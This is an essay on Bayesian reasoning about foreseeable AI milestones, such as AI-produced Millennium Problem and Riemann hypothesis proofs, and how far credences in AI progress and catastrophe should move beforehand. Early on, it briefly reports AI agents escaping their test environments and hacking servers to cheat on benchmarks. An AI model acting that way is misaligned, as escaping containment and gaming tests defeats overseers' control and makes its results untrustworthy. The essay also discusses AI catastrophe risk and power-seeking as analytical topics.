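# Should foreseeable AI milestones change beliefs about AI progress before they happen?

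## What is the argument for updating before a milestone arrives?

Updating in advance means changing one's beliefs now to reflect what one expects to learn from a future event. In discussions of artificial intelligence, the event is usually a milestone, which is a specific achievement, such as a proof of a famous mathematical conjecture, that someone names beforehand and others can check when it happens. The argument for updating in advance is aimed at people who say they will reconsider their view of AI when it does some particular thing, grant that it will probably do so within a few years, and still keep their current view. According to the argument, this is inconsistent, because anyone who expects to see the achievement and expects it to change their mind should already have moved much of the way toward the new view.

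In his essay *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, posted on 15 September, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalled how researchers in his field answered talk of an AI takeover twenty years earlier. They said that a superintelligence would not emerge from a hacker's basement without warning. The world would first see AI agents escaping containment and hacking websites, and then AI systems solving major mathematical problems, perhaps even the Millennium Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes of $1 million in 2000. Then, they said, it would be time to panic. Aaronson wrote that even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed to this. It was easy to agree because the signs seemed so remote. Aaronson's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes how, around 2008, he and most of those colleagues thought worries about AI "comically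 premature".

In August 2026, Aaronson noted in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that AI agents had broken out of their test environments and hacked into servers to cheat on the benchmarks they were taking. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Millennium Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Aaronson was angry at people who responded that of course AI could do that, and then named a new test, usually one that AI would pass the following year. He called this a "neverending shell game". He wrote that his own position was only that of a sceptic of 2006 who had read the news since, and he called accepting the reality of powerful AI at this stage "the epistemic bare minimum".

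Updating in advance goes beyond Aaronson's bare minimum, which is that people keep their word after the event. A researcher who named the Millennium Problems as the time to panic had already said what they would conclude from a solution. To update in advance, they only had to estimate how likely a solution was. If in early 2026 they thought one was likely within a few years, they had no need to wait until September to start revising their beliefs.

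### Some vocabulary, and a leaking roof

A tenant suspects that her roof leaks. Her credence in a leak, meaning how probable she thinks it is on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.3. She knows that a night of heavy rain would leave a damp patch on the ceiling nine times in ten if the roof leaks, and one time in ten if it is sound, because of condensation. A patch would be evidence of a leak because it is more probable if the roof leaks than if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence, is 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9. If the ratio were 1, a patch would give her no reason to change her mind. Her conditional credence is the credence she gives to a leak on the supposition that a patch appears. She calculates it by multiplying her initial odds of 3 to 7 by 9, which gives odds of 27 to 7, or a credence of about 0.79.

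Now suppose heavy rain is on its way and the tenant says she is 90 per cent sure she will find a patch in the morning. She still puts her credence that the roof leaks at 0.3 tonight, rising to 0.79 if a patch appears. These numbers are inconsistent. Even if a dry ceiling would make her certain that the roof is sound, her credence tonight should be at least 0.9 times 0.79, or about 0.71. Perhaps a patch is much less likely than she says (on her original figures its probability is only 0.34), or perhaps it would persuade her less than she thinks. If neither is true, she should raise her credence tonight and put out buckets now.

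### The argument in numbered form

For AI, the place of the leak goes to a progress hypothesis, the broader claim about AI that a person takes the milestone to be evidence for. An example is the claim that AI will do most AI research by 2030. The argument then runs:

1. The milestone will probably happen by a given date.
2. Seeing it happen would raise one's credence in the progress hypothesis.
3. The credence one would then hold would be reasonable.
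4. Therefore today's credence in the progress hypothesis must already reflect the milestone.

Today's credence in a claim about AI progress should be at least the probability of the milestone multiplied by the credence one would hold after seeing it. Someone who gives a milestone a probability of 0.8, and who would go to 0.6 on seeing it, cannot consistently be below 0.48 now. Their credence can still rise when the milestone happens, because it might not have happened, but the more likely the milestone is, the less room there is for a rise. The argument therefore has little force against someone who expects the milestone to change their view only slightly. It applies to people who call a milestone likely and say it would overturn their view, but who haven't adjusted their view at all in advance.

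The argument does not show which of the conflicting attitudes is mistaken. A sceptic can reasonably respond that the milestone is improbable after all, or that it would not mean much, but giving either answer before the event commits them to it. For example, a sceptic who says in March that a solved Millennium Problem would mean little can say so again when one is solved in September without playing Aaronson's shell game. However, they can no longer cite the problem as something that would change their mind.

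### Where the argument comes from

By an elementary theorem much older than the debate about AI, today's credence equals the probability-weighted average of the credences one may hold after looking at the evidence. The theorem's popular name comes from *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. His first example is from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches. Spee wrote in 1631 that accusers took a wicked life as proof of guilt, and a virtuous life as proof too, on the grounds that witches pretend to be virtuous. Probability theory rules this out, because if virtue is evidence of witchcraft, wickedness has to be evidence against it. A sceptic who keeps moving the test makes a related mistake by treating each AI failure as support for their low opinion of AI without revising that opinion after a success. If failure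 at a task counts against a progress hypothesis, success at the same task has to count in its favour.

Yudkowsky wrote in his essay that the mere expectation of meeting evidence should not shift a person's beliefs before they have seen it. This seems to rule out updating in advance, but he was describing a person whose credences already fit together. Such a person has nothing to adjust because they have allowed for the milestone from the start. The tenant with the damp ceiling has not, so she can revise her 0.3 without learning anything new about the roof. In doing so, she repairs an inconsistency among beliefs she already holds.

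The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the theorem to AI in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He had watched people try OpenAI's GPT-4, find it better than earlier models, and become much more worried that AI might cause a catastrophe. This made sense for people who had not expected AI to improve so fast. But anyone could foresee that GPT-5 would be better still, and people who did should not also have been able to predict that seeing it would, on average, make them more worried. Carlsmith thought that people can firmly predict that AI will soon do remarkable things, yet the prediction can feel unreal to them until they see it happen.

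He used his own estimates as an example. In a 2021 report, he put the probability that people would build sufficiently advanced AI systems by 2070 at 65 per cent, and the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by then at 5 per cent. Dividing the second figure by the first gives about an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe if such systems were built. His figures therefore implied that he would be roughly 92 per cent confident of survival once machines outstripped humans in science and strategy. When he imagined that situation, he expected to be much more frightened than that, and soon after publishing the report he more than doubled his estimate of the risk. He was able to find the fault by imagining his reaction to such systems, without waiting for a new one to appear.

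### Evidence for what?

The most common example of such a milestone is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line in the plane of complex numbers, which is a precise claim about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. A proof became the usual example because the hypothesis was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics, experts expected a proof to need new ideas, and writers on AI had been using the example for years before a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the hypothesis in November 2026.

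*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) traces part of that history to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which imagines an AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware to work on the Riemann hypothesis. In 2024, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said more plainly that he would not want to meet an AI that could prove the hypothesis, and that if one did, mathematicians' jobs would be "the least of our problems" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*). His statement is a conditional credence in everyday words, but it leaves open what the larger problems would be, and much of the disagreement over milestones comes from leaving that open. People have at least four kinds of progress hypothesis in mind, and a single milestone can be strong evidence for one and almost none for another.

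A proof by a language model bears most directly on hypotheses about the limits of current methods, since a single success refutes the claim that language models cannot produce one. It is much weaker evidence against the broader claim that such models lack general competence. Williams points out that the ability behind the proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, in which case the same models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

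Others concern arrival dates, such as the year in which AI will do most AI research. The link from mathematics to these dates is weaker, and people dispute it. Häggström, a mathematician, argues that mathematical ability has much in common with the ability to do AI research, and takes the results of 2026 as a sign that AI may start improving itself within months. On the day of the proof, Yudkowsky argued similarly that the methods should carry over to anything with a definite test of success, including improving AI (reproduced in Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Williams finds the resemblance between mathematics and AI research plausible but adds that nobody knows whether it holds.

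The same proof is weak evidence about economic effects. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, expects a great upheaval for mathematicians but little immediate use for the theorem. Mathematicians had assumed it was true for decades, so the main practical result is that some papers can drop a caveat. Any conclusion about wages or output also depends on the premise that the same ability transfers to ordinary paid work.

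A milestone may do little by itself to raise the estimated risk of catastrophe. If some achievement had persuaded Carlsmith in 2021 that the advanced systems were certain to arrive by 2070, and had changed none of his other estimates, his credence in catastrophe would have risen from 5 per cent to about 8. A bigger increase would require the milestone to be evidence about how dangerous such systems are once they exist, or about how much time people have to prepare, and a proof about prime numbers has no obvious bearing on the danger. A sceptic can therefore consistently accept the argument for updating early on one hypothesis and reject it on another, so anyone making the argument has to say which hypothesis they mean.

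### Where critics push back

The argument assumes that the milestone is foreseeable, which looks weakest in the case that made the argument topical, the Riemann proof. Häggström reports that days before the proof, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was a solution in 2035. People who are surprised by an event are not wrong to change their minds when it happens, and Carlsmith makes the same point about GPT-4.

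Critics of the second premise say that milestones turn out to be weaker evidence than they seemed beforehand, and Carlsmith gives chess as an example. After the Riemann proof, some commentators suggested that the problem must have been easier than everyone thought. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares accepted the point but replied that finding much more efficient AI algorithms might then also be easier than expected. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede denied that the result was a proof in the sense that matters, because a proof should give people understanding.

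Such replies are not always evasions, though they can sound like the shell game. People who see a milestone reached also see how it was reached, perhaps by brute force or by a new idea, while a conditional credence formed beforehand has to average over the ways it might happen. A person may therefore honestly update less than they said they would if the milestone was reached in one of the less impressive ways. But if they expect every milestone to disappoint them like this, they cannot honestly keep saying that the next one will change their mind.

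Expecting to hold a different credence later is a reason to update now only if the later credence deserves trust. Carlsmith imagines someone with a phobia of flying who knows they will think a crash far more likely once on board. They should not raise their estimate today. With AI, he tends to trust his later self, who will have seen more, but he calls this a judgement call.

A last objection is that the step from the premises to the conclusion assumes people have a full and orderly set of probabilities. Carlsmith gives a dialogue in which one speaker presses another for the probability that the next president will be a potato. The other says one in 10<sup>50</sup>, then changes it to one in 10<sup>40</sup>, and is accused of irrationality for moving by a factor of ten billion on no evidence. The accusation is silly, since neither number expressed a settled belief. But that excuse is harder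 to make about a milestone that someone has chosen themselves, called likely, and said would change their mind.

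## What does probability theory require of beliefs about a foreseeable milestone?

Someone who calls a milestone likely and says it would change their mind has committed to a probability for the milestone and a credence they would hold after seeing it. If they also say what they would believe if the deadline passed without it, then what they should believe today is determined by a rule that takes a few lines to derive.

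### The theorem, line by line

Let H be the progress hypothesis and let E be the event that the milestone happens by its deadline. P(H) is today's credence in H, and P(H|E) is the conditional credence in H given E. The milestone either happens or it doesn't, so the ways in which H could be true divide into two groups that do not overlap:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

By definition, P(H|E) equals P(H and E) divided by P(E). Multiplying both sides by P(E) gives P(H and E) = P(E)P(H|E), and the same step for not-E gives P(H and not-E) = P(not-E)P(H|not-E). Putting both into the first line gives

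P(H) = P(E)P(H|E) + P(not-E)P(H|not-E)

This is conservation of expected evidence, with the probabilities of seeing and not seeing the milestone as the weights.

The derivation constrains only the credences that a person holds at a single moment. It applies to their future credences only if they will adopt the matching conditional credence once they learn whether E happened. On that assumption, today's credence equals the expected value of tomorrow's. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

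Rearranging the last line gives a kind of balance sheet:

P(E)[P(H|E) − P(H)] = P(not-E)[P(H) − P(H|not-E)]

The rise in credence if the milestone happens, multiplied by the probability that it happens, must equal the fall if it doesn't, multiplied by the probability that it doesn't. So if the milestone is likely and would raise credence slightly, its failure to happen must lower credence by more. Wagenmakers's *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* cites a 1983 paper by the statistician Goldstein for the theorem and illustrates the same balance with two rival models that start out equally probable. If the data would on average raise a model's probability from 0.50 to 0.60 when it is true, they must on average lower it to 0.40 when it is false.

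A common position is inconsistent with this equation. A sceptic says that a proof would raise their credence to 0.5, but that a missed deadline would not change it, because AI might simply need longer. If so, the right-hand side is zero, and the left-hand side must be zero too. Since the sceptic thinks a proof is possible, their credence must already be 0.5.

A missed deadline here means only that nobody saw the milestone happen. Demski (2019), in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, points out that the expected change in belief from making an observation must balance the expected change from not making it. The absence of a proof is therefore evidence even if nobody has shown that AI cannot prove the conjecture, though it may be very weak evidence. If a proof has a 2 per cent chance of appearing this month and would raise a person's credence by 30 percentage points, a month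 without one should lower it by about 0.6 of a point, which few people would notice.

### An inconsistent sceptic

Suppose H is the claim that AI will do most AI research by 2030, and the milestone is a proof of some named conjecture by the end of 2028. A sceptic gives the proof a probability of 0.6. They would give H a probability of 0.5 if the milestone is met and 0.15 if it isn't. Together, these estimates imply a current probability for H of (0.6 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 0.15) = 0.36. But when asked directly about H, the sceptic says 0.2.

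The sceptic has to change at least one of the four numbers. Changing any one of them is enough, except the 0.15, because the proof alone contributes 0.30 even if the sceptic would drop to zero after a missed deadline.

| What the sceptic changes | Probability of the proof | Credence in H if it happens | Credence in H today | Likelihood ratio of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's credence | 0.6 | 0.5 | **0.36** | 1.8 |
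| The probability of the proof | **0.14** | 0.5 | 0.2 | 4 |
| The credence they would hold after it | 0.6 | **0.23** | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Smaller changes to two numbers would also bring the total to 0.2, for example by setting the probability of the proof to 0.4 and the credence after it to 0.275.

The likelihood ratios show why the original numbers were inconsistent. To move from 0.2 to 0.5, the sceptic would have to find the proof four times as probable if H is true as if it is false. But they are 80 per cent confident that H is false, and if it is, evidence that favours H this strongly should be rare. They can keep both the 0.2 and the move to 0.5 only if they expect no proof. If they are confident that a proof is coming even though H is probably false, they have to treat it as weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2.

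All three rows satisfy the theorem, so it gives no reason to prefer one to another. The choice depends on facts about AI and mathematics, and on how the sceptic arrived at each number. Someone who reached 0.2 after years of studying how AI laboratories work, and said 0.6 because a friend pressed them for a figure, should probably lower the 0.6. Someone who has followed machine proofs closely but never thought much about AI research has better reason to give up the 0.2. People who argue for updating in advance usually have this last case in mind, and they are right only when the other numbers are better supported than today's credence.

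The choice also determines how the sceptic may react if the proof arrives. A sceptic who had raised their credence in advance goes from 0.36 to 0.5. One who had thought the proof improbable goes from 0.2 to 0.5, which is a large but proper change. One who had decided that the proof would mean little should end up at 0.23, and if they end up at 0.5 instead, they were wrong about how much the proof would change their credence.

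### Expecting evidence and having it

The sceptic who goes from 0.2 to 0.36 has learned nothing about AI. Like the tenant with the leaking roof, they have only corrected an inconsistency in their beliefs. This does not break the rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* against changing a belief merely because evidence is expected.

Yudkowsky later seemed to break his own rule when he wrote that people should sometimes be able to tell, before learning any specifics about a subject, which way those specifics would move their beliefs. *Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"* (2022) defends the remark by treating the theorem as an instruction for setting one's present confidence. If almost anything a person might discover would make them more confident in H, their present confidence is too low and they should raise it.

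A commenter on that essay gave the planning fallacy as an everyday example. Almost any particular setback would make people raise their estimate of how long a project will take. They agree, if asked, that some setback is likely, yet they plan as if there will be none. Suppose a family thinks a new kitchen will take six weeks if all goes well and ten if something goes wrong, with an 80% chance that something goes wrong. By their own figures, they should expect it to take 9.2 weeks. They can change the plan from six weeks to nine before any setback happens, because they already believed one was likely and had left that belief out of the plan.

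Coming to expect a milestone is different, because new evidence usually causes the change. Suppose the sceptic's credence in H is 0.36, and today an AI proves a closely related result, which raises their probability for the full proof to 0.8. If the related result bears on H only by making the proof more likely, their credence in H should rise to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.15, or 0.43. Without such news, the sceptic must not raise their credence next month on the grounds that the proof is still on its way, because the 0.36 already includes that expectation. Yudkowsky's rule forbids counting it again.

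### A milestone that is certain to happen

Putting the theorem into P(H|E) − P(H) gives a formula for how much a milestone can raise a credence:

P(H|E) − P(H) = P(not-E)[P(H|E) − P(H|not-E)]

In the sceptic's case, where today's credence is 0.36, the rise is 0.4 × 0.35, or 0.14. The bracket on the right cannot exceed 1, so the rise cannot exceed the probability that the milestone does not happen. Someone who is 95 per cent sure of a milestone cannot consistently expect it to raise their credence in anything by more than 5 percentage points, however dramatic the milestone is.

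If the probability is 1, the rise is zero. An event that is sure to happen is equally probable whether H is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The person's credence today must therefore already equal their credence after learning that the event happened.

People who are certain that a milestone will be reached can still learn from the date. Suppose a mathematician is certain that an AI will prove some conjecture by the end of 2032, and is estimating the probability that AI will do most AI research by 2035. She gives a probability of 0.3 to a proof by the end of 2028, 0.4 to a proof in 2029 or 2030, and 0.3 to a proof in 2031 or 2032. Her credence in the claim about AI research would be 0.6 in the first case, 0.3 in the second and 0.1 in the third. Her credence today should therefore be (0.3 × 0.6) + (0.4 × 0.3) + (0.3 × 0.1) = 0.33. A proof by the end of 2028 would nearly double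 it, and if 2028 ends without one, it should drop to about 0.21. Similarly, people who had always been sure that an AI would one day prove the Riemann hypothesis, but had expected to wait until the 2030s, had something to learn in November 2026.

People are much more often certain that something will happen eventually than certain about the year, which is a practical reason to put a deadline on a milestone. If someone says "I'll reconsider when AI proves a great theorem" and has no doubt that it will, they have no reason to wait unless they add a date.

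### GPT-6 and the thirty-dollar ticket

Carlsmith worked through a case of this kind in 2023, when GPT-6 was still hypothetical. He imagined a person who is 80 per cent sure that it will be "scary smart", by their own definition. They put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 50 per cent if GPT-6 is scary smart and 10 per cent if it isn't. Their overall probability of catastrophe should be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, which is 42 per cent.

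However, someone asked for that overall probability before GPT-6 comes out may not split it into cases at all, and may just say 10 per cent. Or they may split it but feel little about a model that is still years away, and guess 20 per cent if GPT-6 is scary smart and 10 per cent if not, which gives 18 per cent overall. Then GPT-6 comes out, it is as smart as they predicted, and their probability rises to 50 per cent.

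This story contains two separate faults. The person who says 10 per cent while holding conditional credences of 50 and 10 per cent has violated the theorem, as simple arithmetic shows. The person at 18 per cent has consistent credences (80, 20, 10 and 18 per cent), which would pass any check that looked only at what they believe today. Their fault is that 20 per cent is a bad prediction of what they will think when they see the model.

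Carlsmith illustrates this second fault with a bet. A ticket pays $100 if there is a catastrophe, and someone offers to buy it from the person for $30 if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart. The person puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent, which makes the ticket worth only $20 to them, so they agree. When GPT-6 does turn out to be scary smart, their estimate jumps to 50 per cent, and they have to sell the ticket for $30 although they now value it at $50.

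Carlsmith sets aside the question of how anyone would collect on a bet about the end of the world, but a bookmaker can avoid it by selling the ticket back. The person now values the ticket at $50 and will pay $45 for it, so the bookmaker makes $15 without waiting to see whether the catastrophe happens. To profit even if GPT-6 disappoints, the bookmaker adds a side bet at the start, paying the person $3 if the model is scary smart and collecting $12 if it isn't. This bet is exactly fair at a probability of 80 per cent. The person then loses $12 whatever happens, despite having accepted only bets that looked fair or better at the time. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

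The scheme works only if the bookmaker foresees the jump and the victim doesn't. A person who foresaw it would refuse the $30. They would still have to decide whether 20 or 50 per cent is the better judgement, which depends on whether they should trust their later reaction.

A jump in credence after GPT-6 does not by itself prove a fault either, because the earlier conditional credence is an average over many ways the model might turn out. Carlsmith gives the example of a person whose credence averages 10 per cent if GPT-6 is scary smart, but who allows a 5 per cent chance of going to 99 per cent on seeing it and a 5 per cent chance of going nearly to zero. These credences are consistent as long as they average about 5.6 per cent in the other cases, but the person cannot consistently expect the jump.

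### How far can a credence be expected to rise?

The examples so far all need a named milestone, but Carlsmith also gives a limit that covers all possible evidence: nobody should think there is more than a 1 in x chance that their credence in something will grow x-fold. Someone whose credence is 1 per cent should give at most a 50 per cent chance that it will ever reach 2 per cent, and at most a 10 per cent chance that it will ever reach 10 per cent.

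For a single future date, this is Markov's inequality. Let c be today's credence, and let q be the probability that the credence on that date will be at least xc. Credences cannot be negative, so the other cases contribute at least zero to the expected credence, which is therefore at least qxc. By the theorem, the expected credence equals c, so qxc is at most c, and q is at most 1/x.

A person who checks their credence once a year for ten years has ten chances to find that it has reached ten times its starting value. Adding up a 10 per cent limit for each year gives 100 per cent, which rules out nothing. An inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939 limits the probability across all dates together. *A Generalisation of Ville’s Inequality to Monotonic Lower Bounds and Thresholds* (Koolen, Pérez-Ortiz and Lardy, 2025) states that if a non-negative quantity’s expected next value is never above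 its present value, the probability that it ever reaches a threshold C is at most its starting value divided by C. A credence that is a martingale meets this condition, so if it starts at c, the probability that it ever reaches x times c is again at most 1/x.

Ramdas's proof in *Proof of Ville's inequality* stops the process the first time it reaches the threshold. For credences, this means that the person keeps the first value that reaches the target. Stopping early cannot make a fair game favourable, so the expected value of the stopped credence is still no higher than c, and the argument for a single date applies to it. Ramdas adds that the limit is tighter if the process tends to overshoot the threshold. If a person at 1 per cent would land at 4 per cent on average whenever they passed 2 per cent, their chance of ever passing 2 per cent is at most 25 per cent.

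Koolen and colleagues also explain why extra dates don't raise the maximum chance of reaching the threshold. The best chance comes from a single all-or-nothing attempt. For someone at 1 per cent hoping to reach 10, that would be one decisive test with a 10 per cent chance of taking them there and a 90 per cent chance of taking them to zero. Their probability cannot rise again from zero, so later dates would not give them another chance.

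The limit matters most for people with very low credences. Carlsmith describes somebody who puts the probability of catastrophe from AI below one in a thousand because no leading scientific journal has published the case for it. If there is a 10 per cent chance that one will publish it within ten years, and publication would raise this person's credence above 1 per cent, their credence should already be above one in a thousand.

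His main example is the philosopher David Thorstad, who reviewed Carlsmith's 2021 report and put the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at 0.00002 per cent, or one in five million. Someone with that estimate can give it at most a one in ten thousand chance of ever rising to 0.2 per cent, and at most a one in fifty thousand chance of ever reaching 1 per cent. If they had thought it more likely than not that GPT-6 would be as impressive as it turned out to be, their estimate after seeing it would still have to be below one in 2.5 million.

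Thorstad gave a 75 per cent probability to the advanced systems in question arriving by 2070. His overall estimate was so low because he gave tiny probabilities to later steps in the argument, including 0.1 per cent to the premise about how hard it would be to align such systems. A milestone that made their arrival certain, and changed nothing else, would raise his estimate by only a third, to about one in 3.75 million. He could therefore have predicted every mathematical result of 2026 and still held the same estimate.

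Evidence about the danger itself is a harder test. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines the thesis that AI agents with very different goals would tend to seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. He argues that none of its leading defences establishes it in a form strong enough to support the case for catastrophe. That is a reason for a low credence, but not obviously for near-certainty that nobody will ever produce a better defence or an experiment that establishes the thesis. Anyone who allows even a one in a thousand chance that something will raise their credence to 1 per cent must already have a credence of at least one in 100,000, which is fifty times Thorstad's figure.

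Thorstad replies in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025) that very low probabilities are the normal starting point for strong claims about the long-term future. Countless such claims compete and most of them cannot be true together, so a claim needs substantial argument before it deserves even a modest probability. He would put the hypothesis that everyone in the future will be tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols below one in 10<sup>100</sup>. Richard Yetter-Chappell, a philosopher whom the essay criticises, answered that such dystopias are far less credible than the claims in dispute. The 1/x limit suggests a way to tell the cases apart. Nobody expects to find good evidence for the carols hypothesis, so a tiny credence in it fits the tiny chance of being persuaded. But researchers are testing AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and a person who thinks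 those tests could well find it cannot treat catastrophe from AI the same way. According to Carlsmith, Thorstad has since called his estimate of one in five million "too generous", but also doubts that estimating the risk makes good methodological sense.

The limit also applies to people who are nearly certain of catastrophe. Someone who puts catastrophe at 99.99 per cent gives survival a probability of 0.01 per cent. Falling to 99 per cent would mean a hundredfold rise in their credence in survival, so they can give that change at most a 1 per cent chance. The calculation has to use survival because the 1/x rule limits only rises in credence. For example, a person at 10 per cent can consistently expect a 60 per cent chance of dropping to 5 per cent, provided that they would otherwise rise to 17.5 per cent. That drop would raise their credence in the opposite claim only from 90 to 95 per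 cent, and the rule allows a rise of that size a chance of up to about 95 per cent.

A single increase by a small factor proves little about the earlier estimate. Carlsmith more than doubled his own 5 per cent estimate soon after publishing it. That estimate implied a chance below one half of such an increase, but events with such chances happen constantly. A jump from one in five million to 20 per cent is much stronger evidence against the earlier estimate, which implied that the chance of such a jump was no more than one in a million. Carlsmith thinks someone who makes this jump should doubt the old estimate rather than resist the new one, because it is much more probable that the old number was far too low, or never came with any real expectations about the future, than that a one-in-a-million event has just occurred.

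## Can it be rational to expect your belief to move in a known direction?

The theorem requires only that the average change in a belief be zero, so a probable small rise can balance an improbable large fall. A sceptic can therefore think that next year's AI systems will probably leave them slightly more impressed without having to be more impressed today, as long as there is a balancing small chance that they will end up much less impressed. People often mistakenly take the theorem to mean that nobody should be able to tell which way their next change of mind will go.

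Carlsmith gives the example of a person who is 99 per cent sure that Donald Trump won an election and is about to open the newspaper that will settle it. They should be 99 per cent sure that their credence is about to rise to 100 per cent. But they can't move to 100 in advance, because there is a 1 per cent chance that they will read that he lost and drop to zero. The 99 per cent chance of gaining one point exactly offsets the 1 per cent chance of losing 99. Similarly, a person who has already allowed for a likely milestone can still expect their credence to rise a little when it happens.

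### Why evidence should be expected to favour the truth

Carlsmith suggests that people should usually expect evidence to push them further towards whatever they already think more likely. For example, a voter about to watch a debate might give a candidate a 90 per cent chance of winning the election. If eventual election winners win such debates 80 per cent of the time, and eventual losers win them 30 per cent of the time, the voter should put the candidate's chance of winning the debate at 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 75 per cent. A debate win would raise the voter's credence in an election win to 96 per cent, and a defeat would lower it to 72 per cent. The voter is therefore three times as likely to become more confident as less confident, but the average of the two credences, weighted by the chance of each debate result, is still 90 per cent.

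*Posterior Probabilities* (Hart and Rinott, 2020) proves a general result behind such cases. It compares Alice, who is unsure whether a hypothesis H is true, with Carroll, who knows that it is. Neither has seen the next piece of evidence. Alice expects her credence in H to stay the same on average, while Carroll expects Alice's credence to rise.

The proof is short. Let p be Alice's credence in H today, and q her credence after she sees some evidence s. By Bayes' rule,

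q = p × P(s|H) / P(s)

which rearranges to

P(s|H) = (q/p) × P(s)

Here P(s) is Alice's probability for the evidence, and P(s|H) is Carroll's. If the evidence would raise Alice's credence, q is greater than p, so Carroll thinks the evidence more probable than she does, and he thinks it less probable if it would lower her credence. He therefore expects her later credence to be higher, on average, than her current one, unless the evidence has no bearing on H.

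Multiplying each possible q by the probability Carroll gives it and adding the results gives the average of q², divided by p. This equals p + Var(q)/p, so the gap is Var(q)/p. In the debate example, if the candidate is going to win, the voter's credence after the debate will average 91.2 per cent. If the candidate is going to lose, it will average 79.2 per cent. The voter doesn't know which will happen, and weighting the two averages by 0.9 and 0.1 gives 90 per cent again.

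A sceptic who gives a progress hypothesis a 10 per cent probability is therefore 90 per cent sure of living in a world where the evidence will, on average, make them more sceptical. Carlsmith asks people who think an AI catastrophe is unlikely whether they really expect to become more sceptical. They should expect, for example, a slump in AI progress or better methods for inspecting what AI systems are doing. If they privately expect to grow more worried, their current estimate may be too low. Carlsmith wishes he had questioned himself harder about this when he gave his own estimate of 5 per cent.

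People who are already worried can make the opposite mistake. In 2018, Carlsmith overheard one such person say they would accept empirical arguments for concern, "but only a priori arguments for comfort". This violates the theorem, as Spee's accusers did when they counted both vice and virtue as proof of witchcraft.

### A river and a car trip

Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with examples in which someone should expect their belief to move away from the likely truth. In one, a person in a boat is 80 per cent sure that there is a waterfall two miles down the river. If there isn't one, a sign a mile down will say so. If there is a waterfall, they think there is a 10 per cent chance that it is big enough to kill them, so their credence in dying is 8 per cent. They are also 80 per cent confident that they will pass the one-mile point without seeing a sign, and their credence in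 dying will then be 10 per cent. So their credence in dying will probably rise, even though they will probably survive.

This is consistent with Hart and Rinott's result, which concerns averages. Suppose the boater is going to survive. Then there is a 78 per cent chance that the lack of a sign will lower their credence in surviving from 92 to 90 per cent, and a 22 per cent chance that a sign will raise it to 100 per cent. Their average credence afterwards is about 92.2 per cent, slightly higher than before, even though the observation will most likely mislead them.

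In Grace's other example, someone plans to start a long drive at 3 pm. There is a 10 per cent chance that the trip will be cancelled, and the drive carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of an accident. In the morning, their credence that they will have an accident that day should be 0.09 per cent. If the trip isn't cancelled, it should rise gradually to 0.1 per cent by 3 pm, then fall towards zero as they cover the distance without an accident.

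Some views about AI have the same structure. A person may think somebody will probably build very advanced AI by 2070, think it would carry a small risk of catastrophe, and doubt that anyone can learn much about the risk beforehand. They should expect to become more worried as the AI comes closer, and to relax once the danger has passed. Carlsmith points out that this pattern requires the bad news to arrive late. If the boater could hear the difference between a large waterfall and a small one from a mile away, their fear would probably start to fall much sooner.

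The foreseeable rise is also limited. In the river example, it is two percentage points. If the boater sees no sign and raises their estimate of the chance of death from 10 to 50 per cent, the missing sign cannot justify the increase, because they had already allowed for not seeing one. Either they noticed something else about the river, or the 10 per cent was never a serious estimate.

A reader on the forum LessWrong replied to Carlsmith that evidence can point away from the truth for a long time. If a waterfall lies at the end of a river, every clear mile before it makes the boater less worried. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of a waterfall somewhere in the next ten miles, with each mile equally likely. After nine clear miles, the boater's credence has fallen to about 9 per cent, even if the waterfall is in the tenth.

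The reader's point is correct, and Hart and Rinott's result still holds because it averages over all the places where the waterfall might be. If there is a waterfall, it has a 10 per cent chance of appearing in the first mile, which would raise the boater's credence to 100 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance of not appearing, which would lower it to about 47 per cent. Her expected credence is therefore 52.6 per cent, up from 50. Hart and Rinott warn that evidence may be misleading on average when a hypothesis is true in one particular way. In their example, Alice has a credence of two-thirds in a hypothesis that could be true in two ways, and if it is true in one of those ways, we should expect her credence to fall to about 65.7 per cent. Similarly, if AI comes to do most AI research by 2030 because of a sudden discovery in 2029, the evidence in 2027 and 2028 may well look discouraging.

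False hypotheses can also gain support for a while. In a later paper with the same main title, Hart and Rinott (2022) show that even with coin tosses, average credence in a false hypothesis can rise and fall many times on its way to zero. Suppose a bag holds three coins that land heads 50, 60 and 90 per cent of the time, and someone draws the 60 per cent coin without knowing which it is. After one toss, their credence that they hold the fair coin rises on average from 33.3 to 35 per cent, because the toss mostly counts against the 90 per cent coin. Similarly, if AI will first do most AI research in 2032, this year's evidence may make the wrong date of 2030 seem more likely by counting against 2050, which is further off.

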